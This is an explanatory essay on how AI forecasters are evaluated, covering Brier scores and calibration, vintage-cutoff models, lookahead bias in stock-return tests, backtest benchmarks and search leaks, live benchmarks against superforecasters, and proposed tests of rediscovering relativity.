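A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure this, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* sorts the forecasts into ten equal ranges of probability and compares the average forecast in each with the share of events that happened. A model that is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones can have a good Brier score even if it is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If 5 per cent of all pairs of states go to war, a model that answers 5 per cent for every pair is calibrated but doesn't show which pairs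 are more likely to fight.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a 1930 model whether Germany and Poland will go to war with each other before the end of 1940, and the model gives a 30 per cent chance. They did go to war, so its score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

That is worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip, but a better comparison is the base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in war. Suppose 5 per cent of comparable pairs of neighbouring states before 1930 fought within ten years (I made up this figure and the forecasts to keep the arithmetic simple). A forecast of 5 per cent would have scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 on this question, so the model looks far better than the base rate.

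Suppose the tester asks about nine more pairs of states, none of which fought. The model could have reached its 30 per cent in many ways, and the extra questions help to tell them apart.

| Forecaster | Germany and Poland | Each of the nine other pairs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 0.0925 |
| Model that expects war everywhere | 30% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Model that can tell the pairs apart | 30% | 3% | 0.050 |

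The model that predicts war everywhere now does worse than the base rate. Its forecast for Germany and Poland looked insightful when that was the only question, but it reflected no more knowledge of those two countries than of any others. The model in the last row gave the same answer about Germany and Poland, but its error across all the questions is nearly half that of the base rate.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) makes the same point about modern models and recent questions, that a low Brier score does not by itself show how much a model knows about the individual question. For a vintage model, the base rate should also come from data before the cutoff. A base rate calculated from the whole twentieth century includes the wars that the model is supposed to forecast.

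Ten questions would be far too few for a real test, and even a thousand might be too few if many of the answers depend on the same event. The Second World War, for example, put dozens of pairs of states at war within a few years. If a test asked about each pair, a model that didn't predict the war would get all of those questions wrong, and one that did would get most of them right. Those questions would mostly test a single prediction. Questions about harvests, elections, patents and railway traffic would be more independent of each other.

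### Choosing the questions in hindsight

The example also shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. Someone writing questions in 2026 knows that Germany and Poland went to war and will think of that pair first. If every question were about a pair that fought, a model that always answered 100 per cent would get a perfect score.

Adding an equal number of peaceful pairs does not fix this. If 50 of 1,000 pairs fought, the tester might keep all 50 and pick 50 of the others. A forecaster who cannot tell the pairs apart and answers 5 per cent for each is calibrated for the full set, but scores (0.9025 + 0.0025) ÷ 2 = 0.4525 on the test. One who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The better forecaster looks much worse because war is more common in the test than in the full set. Weighting the peaceful pairs to match their real number would correct the score.

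This problem is extreme in the lists used for the surprise experiments, "On This Day" and Wikipedia's timelines. They contain only events that happened and that later editors thought worth remembering. They leave out the wars that diplomats prevented and the inventions that failed, which a forecaster in 1930 also had to consider.

A question may also give away part of the answer. The sentence about 2020 given to ChronoBERT already mentioned a pandemic that would affect the world economy, which is most of what people in 2015 would have wanted to know. Similarly, asking a 1930 model whether a uranium bomb will destroy a city by 1950 suggests that the questioner had a reason to mention uranium.

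The best protection is to choose the questions by a fixed rule. A tester could take every pair of states that shared a border in 1930, or every forecast printed in a particular newspaper in December of that year, and keep them all, including the dull ones. The rule should use only sources from before the cutoff. Someone who doesn't know the model's answers would then look up the outcomes. It would also help to decide beforehand how to handle awkward cases, such as a question about Austria, which Germany annexed in 1938.

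No one appears to have published such a test of a vintage model by early December 2026. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues report Brier scores for Talkie, whose base model has the best overall score of the models they compared this way. But the task is to recognise real period answers, not to forecast later events. Luo and colleagues mention retrospective forecasting only as a future use. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens at longer horizons.

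According to a summary of their article on the website Active History, the historians Polay and colleagues object that Talkie's announcement confidently claims predictive ability without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment. The announcement does call the surprise curve an early attempt, so the charge of overconfidence is a little harsh. The objection about missing evidence is fair, and publishing a scored set of questions with the model's probabilities would be a good way to address it.

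### News and share prices

Financial economists have tested models with old cutoffs most extensively, because the market provides many outcomes that nobody chose in hindsight. But they measure whether a model's reading of one day's news helps predict the next day's share prices.

He and colleagues used company news from the Dow Jones newswire. For each company and trading day, a language model turned the headlines into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A regression then estimated from past data how these numbers relate to the company's return on the next trading day. Each day, they sorted the companies into ten groups by predicted return, bought the top group, and bet against the bottom one. In the main test, they switched each year to a new version of ChronoBERT or ChronoGPT whose cutoff was before the year of the news. They kept the comparison models the same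 throughout.

The measure of the strategy's performance is its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. With ChronoBERT, the strategy had an average annual return of 61.02 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.72 per cent, giving a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. The test covered January 2008 to July 2023.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
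| ChronoGPT | before the year of the news | 1.6 billion | 4.92 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 8 billion | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | before the year of the news | 149 million | 4.80 |
| BERT | 2018 | 110 million | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | 2019 | 110 million | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | 1963 | 110 million | 3.42 |

Llama's training text covers the whole test period, so it could have included the outcomes of many of these stories. Llama also has about five times as many parameters as ChronoGPT. Neither advantage made a measurable difference, and He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this application.

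StoriesLM was trained on newspapers printed no later than 1963, yet a strategy based on it made 47.53 per cent a year on news from 2008 to 2023. Most of the profit came within two days of the news, which fits a market that takes a little time to respond. The regression supplied the recent knowledge of how markets respond, so the language model only had to represent the headlines well enough for the regression to tell good news from bad. It did not have to foresee events such as the financial crisis, so the experiment is a good test of how well the model reads news but only a weak test of whether it can predict events.

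He and colleagues also tested every yearly version of their models on the whole period. The strategy that switched to a new version each year beat most of the fixed versions, including later ones, although the 2024 version should have done best if information about the future helped. They suggest that a model works best on news when it was trained on the language of the time, since a phrase such as "supply-chain disruptions" had different implications in 2020 and 2024. If so, later training text may improve predictions because the model has memorized what happened, but also worsen them because meanings have changed, and the comparison shows only the net effect.

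### Larger models and the size of the bias

Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test with larger models. They used Dow Jones news from 2014 to May 2020, traded monthly instead of daily, and first removed whatever part of each embedding they could explain by known company characteristics, such as those investors already use to predict returns. This test is harder, so the Sharpe ratios are lower and can't be compared with the ones above. ChronoGPT's base model reached about 0.7, and the versions of PIT-4B reached between 1.0 and 1.5.

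Kelly and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale. PIT-4B has over twice as many parameters as ChronoGPT and about 140 times as much training data, but the data also comes from a different source, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The sample also covers only about six years of monthly returns, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of roughly 0.4, larger than the difference between 0.7 and 1.0.

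They therefore also checked whether one strategy earned anything that another could not explain, using the regression

*r*(target) = α + β × *r*(benchmark) + ε,

where *r* is the monthly return and α is the part of the target's return left over after allowing for the benchmark. The post-trained version of PIT-4B earned an α of 13.07 per cent a year over ChronoGPT's base model. In the other direction, α was 3.36 per cent and not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence of an improvement than the Sharpe ratios alone.

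Kelly and colleagues used the same method to check more directly for lookahead bias. They compared the yearly versions of PIT-4B with the final version, whose training data also included text published after the news it was given. The post-trained yearly versions earned an α of 11.34 per cent over the final version, which earned an only weakly significant 4.49 per cent over them. Later knowledge gave no clear advantage, and may have made the embeddings worse for this purpose. Kelly and colleagues say there is no rigorous explanation for this yet.

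Economists may still be right to worry about lookahead bias, because both experiments use embeddings and a regression that applies the same weights to every company. That setup probably makes it hard to use a memory of what happened to one company on one day, but a model asked directly whether a share will rise can use such a memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling after news of a government loan. Training data often includes both the original news and later articles about how the market reacted, so the model learns the two together. The paper proposes asking a model about a company on a given date without providing any news. If the model still predicts a direction, the prediction can only come from its training data.

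*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) also finds a larger effect when models act as trading agents. In the later of its two test periods, the largest standard models did worse than smaller ones, whereas point-in-time models improved with size. The paper attributes this to large models remembering more of the old price movements, which then mislead them.

The size of the bias therefore depends on how someone uses the model, and a result from one setting does not transfer to another. In their work on instruction-following models, He and colleagues suggest estimating the bias for a given task by comparing ChronoGPT with a modern model of similar size. But the difference would include the effect of the modern model's better training as well as its knowledge of the outcome. A cleaner comparison would use two models trained the same way on equal amounts of text, one with a cutoff before the news and the other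 after it. The twelve DatedGPT models were built for this kind of comparison.

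## Testing modern forecasters on questions already resolved

Researchers have scored modern models on thousands of questions with deadlines, a test not yet run on vintage models. Events after a modern model's cutoff were not in its training data, so a tester can ask about them today and compare the answers with what happened. Unlike a prompted cutoff, this test doesn't require the model to ignore information it was trained on, and modern models are far more capable than Talkie.

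### How to run one

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces a set of 287 questions called FABench. Its procedure is typical:

1. The tester picks a forecast date later than the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test. For FABench this was 1 July 2026.
2. The tester writes yes-or-no questions that were still open on that date and names the source that will settle each one. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter.
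3. When the source publishes the answer, in this case on 13 August, the tester records it and keeps it from the model.
4. The model researches the question with a search tool that should return only pages published before the forecast date.
5. The model gives a probability, and the tester computes its Brier score.

In step 4, the date of publication matters, not the date of the event. The second quarter had ended by 1 July, but its growth figure was not yet public, so the question was still fair.

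FABench reports results on the Brier Index, which turns the score into a number that rises with accuracy:

index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score))

A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Without search, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 55.0, which suggests that the models had not learned many of the outcomes in training. With search, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 58.4. Among the eight models that could search, improvement correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read and only weakly with its score without search, so this kind of backtest measures research as well as reasoning.

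### Benchmarks with resolved questions

Danny Halawi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024, on questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search method of that period. The model wrote a handful of queries and the researchers' program gave it the results, but the model could not follow up on anything it found.

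Another group claimed in the same year that its system was superhuman. On 177 questions from Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. The system also beat the crowd only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Metaculus also suspects leaks, partly because Google had put wrong dates on articles.

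The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to prevent such leaks by saving web pages in advance. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gave each question its own offline collection of tens of thousands of pages. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by December, with about 10,100 pages for each. The forecasters are agents, meaning models that decide what to search for and read. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four commercial models, 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.143, GPT-5.4 with 0.151 and Grok 4.20 with 0.165. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.119 on slightly fewer of the same questions. FutureSearch has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions.

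Because the saved pages never change, researchers can repeat a test and alter one thing at a time. When Liptay and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 another system's research summaries, its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153. So some of its lead came from finding better evidence, not only from judging evidence well.

They also had expert human forecasters read the agent's reasoning on 130 of its worst questions. The experts found serious errors of judgment in 24. In one case, Nigerian university lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike, and their union's president threatened that the next one would be total. The agent put the chance of another long strike at 72 per cent. But the president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide, and no long strike followed. FutureSearch's system took account of progress in the negotiations and gave 30 per cent. Comparing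 forecasts made on the same evidence reveals more about a model's reasoning than the score does.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system in which several agents research a question separately. A supervisor agent then looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50 per cent, so the last step, Platt scaling, moves the probability further from 50.

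They tested the system on past questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes predictions from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. They also built a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (498 questions) | Market questions (1,610) |
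|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | not tested |
| Market price | not available for the full set | 0.1106 |

These are Brier scores, so lower is better. The AIA Forecaster matched the superforecasters on the first set but scored worse than the market on the second.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because forecasters get better (lower) scores on sets full of unlikely events. A forecaster who knows only the base rate averages 0.25 on events with even odds but 0.0475 on events with a 5 per cent chance.

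### Search results from after the forecast date

All these scores depend on the search tool excluding information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, with a forecast date in July. An agent might search for "Google stock price analysis" and get an article that gives the outcome, even if the researchers had told the search service to leave out later articles.

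Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why date limits on web searches fail to keep out later information. Websites update pages without changing the date, and an old article may have today's headlines beside it. Sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. When they searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, one page dated 14 January highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

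To estimate how often this happened to the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues had a language model read the search results and flag any that implied later knowledge. They checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model had flagged 81 results, of which 16 were real leaks, and had missed another 9. It therefore caught 64 per cent of the leaks, which is not very high for what they call a high-recall detector, meaning one that catches nearly everything. They estimate that about 1.65 per cent of all search results leaked something.

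That is a small share, but an agent may see a lot of results. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that saw 20 results would meet at least one leak

1 − (1 − 0.0165)²⁰ ≈ 28 per cent

of the time. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the real figure should be lower. Still, the AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters by only 0.0034. If leaks gave away the answers to just 3 per cent of the questions, and improved the score on each from about 0.11 to zero, they would account for that whole difference.

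Alur and colleagues also tested the system on 64 markets that were still open. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it scored 0.1002, and that 64 markets are too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market price. The result supports the claim that the system is good, but it can't confirm that the system matches the superforecasters.

A search engine can leak information about later events even if every page it returns is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the 2021 Capitol riot. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. A filter that checks pages for later facts would miss this leak, because it comes from the ranking, which favors old pages that later became important.

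### What it costs to close the leaks

Searching an archive of old pages with a method that uses no later information fixes both problems. FABench's archive has about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date, and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Its search starts with a standard formula that counts matching words and gives more weight to rare ones, with all the word statistics taken from the archive. Bench to the Future also uses saved pages, but it orders them with today's Google, which its developers acknowledge could leak later information.

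An archive can't include everything a forecaster at the time could have read. In FABench, searching the news archive alone raised the average score on technology, health and culture questions by 1.7 to 3.5 index points, depending on the subject. When the models could also search the web, the improvement was 4.0 to 6.3 points. The archive probably lacked many of the company and regulator pages these questions depend on.

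To keep later information out of the web search, a language model reviewed each page without being given the question or its answer. It withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages, including some legitimate ones it could not date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) presents another system that lets agents search the web, but its filter is given the answer. According to the FABench paper, that filter blocked a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

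Filtering can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that an updated article may originally have supported the wrong answer. Filtering out the updated article removes the leak, but it also means the agent never sees the original version, which would have misled it at the time.

In FABench, searching only the archive, which held nothing captured after the forecast date, gave about four fifths of the improvement from searching the archive and the web together. Most of the benefit of search therefore didn't depend on leaks. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which agents have no web access and receive dated news articles day by day. The best agent got 25 per cent of its answers right for January to March 2026, but it had to name the outcome itself, which is much harder than giving a probability for yes or no.

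### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak answers even without search, because the tester includes only questions whose answers are known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which was a fair question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include it among resolved questions only if the answer was "no". A model that can tell it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work this out.

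Knowing that a question has already resolved often reveals that the answer is "yes". Halawi's set included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It had resolved by January 2024, twelve years early, which could only happen if the war had occurred. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that set had resolved early, and at least 10 per cent of the questions in another set were trivial for a similar reason.

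Questions written from later news are worse. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90 per cent of the dataset was similarly over-specific, and even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

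They recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time of the test. This leaves fewer questions, and almost none with distant deadlines. The FABench team goes further and finds many of its events in calendars published before the forecast date, such as calendars of company earnings and central bank meetings. A fixed rule then sets the threshold in each question, much like the rule suggested earlier for choosing pairs of states in 1930. But these calendars mostly list routine events, and the team admits that it wrote some questions in the first release knowing the outcomes.

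### One lucky bet

Even with perfect questions and no leaks, the top of a leaderboard can be misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking forecasters in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers would depend on who won the presidential election that November.

Suppose there are 100 questions, each with an 80 per cent chance of "yes" if the Republican wins and 20 per cent if the Democrat wins, and that the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster answers 50 per cent to everything and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes a Republican win and answers 80 per cent. The gambler's expected score is

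- 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 if the Republican wins,
- 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.52 if the Democrat wins.

The average of the two is 0.34, so the gambler is the worse forecaster but has an even chance of beating the honest one. If a second gambler bets on the Democrat, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly come first. The winner of a real forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. Language models can benefit in the same way without a deliberate strategy, because if a benchmark includes dozens of models with different biases, some will happen to lean the right way.

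Questions about the Second World War had the same problem. That problem also makes some benchmarks smaller than they look. The 1,610 market questions in the AIA Forecaster test come from only 322 markets, with each question repeated on five dates.

Adding questions about the same months doesn't help much if one election affects most of the answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a forecaster that gambles would have to be lucky several times. A modern model usually has only one short period between its cutoff and the present, but a point-in-time series can cover more. The twelve DatedGPT models, for example, could each forecast the year after their own cutoff, which would give twelve periods.

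### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark avoids most leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet. For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes rounds of 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from regularly updated data such as share prices and conflict statistics. Live benchmarks still need a strict deadline for forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excludes forecasts that agents completed after the deadline, because by then they could have looked up the results.

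A clean test, on questions that haven't resolved yet, requires waiting. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it, and a question about 2030 will have no answer until 2030. Nobody can repeat the test either. As FutureSearch points out, a developer who changes a prompt can't go back and run last quarter with the old one for comparison. Two systems that enter at different times also answer different questions, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty.

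Models can copy people on live benchmarks, too. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions can include the market price from ten days before the deadline. In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus examined the effect in *The Copier Line*. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Simply repeating the price would have given them a score of about 70.9.

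Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they could have copied, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison with them is fair. But a good score on these questions may reflect the traders' skill more than the model's. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the market price and measuring only what the forecaster adds.

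### How the best systems compare with expert forecasters

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was clearly less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

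By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system ranked first and was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026 and does not seem to have published the results by early December.

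This objection does not apply to a tournament series at Metaculus, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. The organisers compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
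| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between professionals and bots that summer (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

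Bots have also done well against a larger field in the Metaculus Cup. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading the summer competition and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

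The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of these systems are specialised, with their own software for searching and for combining forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Prediction markets are harder to beat. On the 54 FABench questions that also had a Polymarket price, six of the eight models that could search came within three index points of the price, some above it and some below. Without search, all of them did worse than the market.

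*AI forecasting in 2026*, which covers results up to May, did not accept earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims were based on backtests. Live results have since reached roughly the level that Alur and colleagues reported in November 2025. That doesn't show that their backtest was free of leaks, because the models have improved since then.

### The shrinking window

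A backtest can only use questions that were asked after the model's cutoff and have since resolved. New models usually have later cutoffs, so fewer of the existing questions can be used to test them. When Liptay and colleagues published the second edition of Bench to the Future in April 2026, most leading models' training data already extended past the questions in the first edition. The second edition's questions date from October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, already seemed to be using later knowledge to answer them.

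A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told this model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though they note that it could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions from after the model's release. Both options shorten the window further. For a model with a cutoff of May 2026 and a three-month gap, a tester in early December would have questions from about the last three months.

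The FABench team can generate new questions for any date its news archive covers, so it can replace a set that has expired. An earlier run for March 2026 produced 532 questions. But new questions don't lengthen the window, and a few months is too short to test a ten-year forecast.

Training a forecaster on so short a period is also hard. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it can use that to answer another about who would win the primaries. Paleka and colleagues considered putting the training questions in date order, but then the model has always been trained on what happened just before each question, and it learns only to forecast the near future.

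| Type of test | Wait for results | Longest forecast it can score now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | weeks to years | none until the questions resolve | slow, and nobody can repeat it |
| Backtest of a modern model | none | months | leaks through search and the choice of questions |
| Backtest of a vintage model | none | decades | a weak model, and leaks in its training text |

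A live test of a modern system is the best way to evaluate forecasts of next month's inflation or election, and a vintage model adds little. Vintage models are more useful for long forecasts. Talkie's 1930 cutoff leaves 96 years of outcomes to check forecasts against, though the model may be too weak to do much with them. The 2013 version of PIT-4B leaves almost thirteen years, and it could search an archive of old web pages as a modern agent does. That would be a fairly direct way to run the test Evans proposed for a model with a 2019 cutoff.

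## Rediscovering relativity and quantum theory

In a rediscovery test, the tester takes a model whose training text ends before a scientific discovery, describes the problem as scientists saw it at the time, and checks whether the model can reach the discovery. The model has to come up with the answer itself, whereas in forecasting it only has to give the probability of an outcome named in the question. Most proposals use the physics of 1900 to 1915, when Max Planck introduced the quantum and Albert Einstein developed special and then general relativity.

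The most detailed attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a small model on text from before 1900. The model occasionally gave answers that resembled relativity or quantum theory. But Hla's questions already contained much of the reasoning needed to reach those answers, and some later text had got into the training data.

### Hassabis's proposal

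Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. In a TIME interview, Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis asked whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. He contrasted this with solving a mathematical conjecture that someone else has posed. Einstein also had to decide what the problem was, and Hassabis thought AI systems still lacked this ability to generate hypotheses.

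In February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit, Hassabis proposed a 1911 cutoff for the test. A system trained only on knowledge available up to then would have to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said a system that did this would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He later described another version, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target.

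To avoid the cost of training a new model, some researchers test a modern one on a disguised discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. Relativity is very hard to disguise, though the method may work for some other discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment on an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of earlier physics. With the names left in, it was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary one, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing.

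The exception was the choice between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory. The model got this right all 12 times, even without the names, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the variables are called. A modern model could therefore succeed on a disguised relativity problem simply by recognising it.

### What physicists had already published

Even with a perfect cutoff, a model could recall part of the answer, because Planck and Einstein built on work that was already in print.

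| Cutoff | Target | Already in print |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Planck's quantum (December 1900) and Einstein's light quantum (1905) | Newton's theory that light consists of particles; Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical methods; Heinrich Hertz's discovery of the photoelectric effect |
| 1901 | Special relativity (1905) | the Michelson–Morley experiment; the idea that moving objects contract; Joseph Larmor's equations for moving systems |
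| 1911 | General relativity (1915) | special relativity; Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional geometry; Einstein's equivalence principle |

The overlap is largest for special relativity. Its central equations relate the position *x* and time *t* of an event, as one observer measures them, to the values for a second observer moving at speed *v*:

*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*), *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

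and *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a moving clock advances only 0.8 seconds for every second that passes for the observer at rest. Larmor published essentially the same equations in English in *Aether and Matter* in 1900, and Lorentz published his version in 1904.

Larmor and Lorentz believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried light. Lorentz took the true time to be that of a clock at rest in the aether and treated *t*′ as a mathematical aid. Einstein derived the equations from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and so is the speed of light. He concluded that *t*′ is the time a moving clock shows. A model with a 1901 cutoff could reproduce the equations by repeating Larmor's work, so evidence that it had got as far as Einstein would have to include output that rejects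 a single true time.

A 1911 cutoff gives the model even more of Einstein's own work. By then he had published the equivalence principle, under which nobody in a small closed room can tell whether the room is standing still under gravity or accelerating through empty space. He had also used it to calculate that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value general relativity gives. This is a much better starting point than, in TIME's wording, the information Einstein had in the 1900s.

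The model would still have a lot to do. In 1911 Einstein described gravity with one number at each point in space. General relativity needs ten, which together describe the geometry of space and time. Einstein found the mathematics for this with help from Marcel Grossmann, published equations in 1913 that turned out to be wrong, and reached the right ones in November 1915:

*G*<sub>μν</sub> = (8π*G*/*c*⁴) *T*<sub>μν</sub>

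The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side the matter and energy that cause it. A tester could check a proposed theory with numbers. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. General relativity gives a shift per orbit of

Δφ = 6π*GM* ÷ (*a*(1 − *e*²)*c*²),

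where *M* is the Sun's mass, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, and after some 415 orbits, or a century, it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Einstein didn't adjust anything to get this number. A model that derived it from its own theory would provide far better evidence than one that wrote a plausible paragraph about curved space.

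The language of the training text also matters. Einstein, Planck and Minkowski published these papers in German, but almost all the vintage models available for such a test are trained on English. The training text of an English model with a 1911 cutoff therefore lacks much of what Einstein could read, including most of his own work.

### A protocol for the test

Hassabis described the idea in a few sentences. In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a procedure for it, which they call the Einstein Test:

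1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. It assembles the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and the system trains on this and nothing else.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the time. They try not to draw attention to facts whose importance became clear only later.
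4. The system can ask for experiments. If scientists at the time had the result, or could have obtained it, the testers supply it. If the experiment was beyond the equipment of the time, the system can design a different one, which the testers then have to carry out.
5. The test ends when the system announces that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer, or gives up. To pass, it needs a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

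The second step stops developers from training a system towards a particular discovery. It also makes the test very expensive, because each new discovery needs its own dataset and training run. Benrimoh and colleagues leave others to set the practical limits, including how much time the system gets and how many discoveries it must make to pass.

Writing a neutral description for the third step is difficult. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, or the behaviour of light. The question about light would have made sense to a physicist in 1904, but nobody had observed time dilation by then. It was a prediction of the theory, first measured directly in 1938. A system asked to explain it would learn one of the theory's strangest results from the question.

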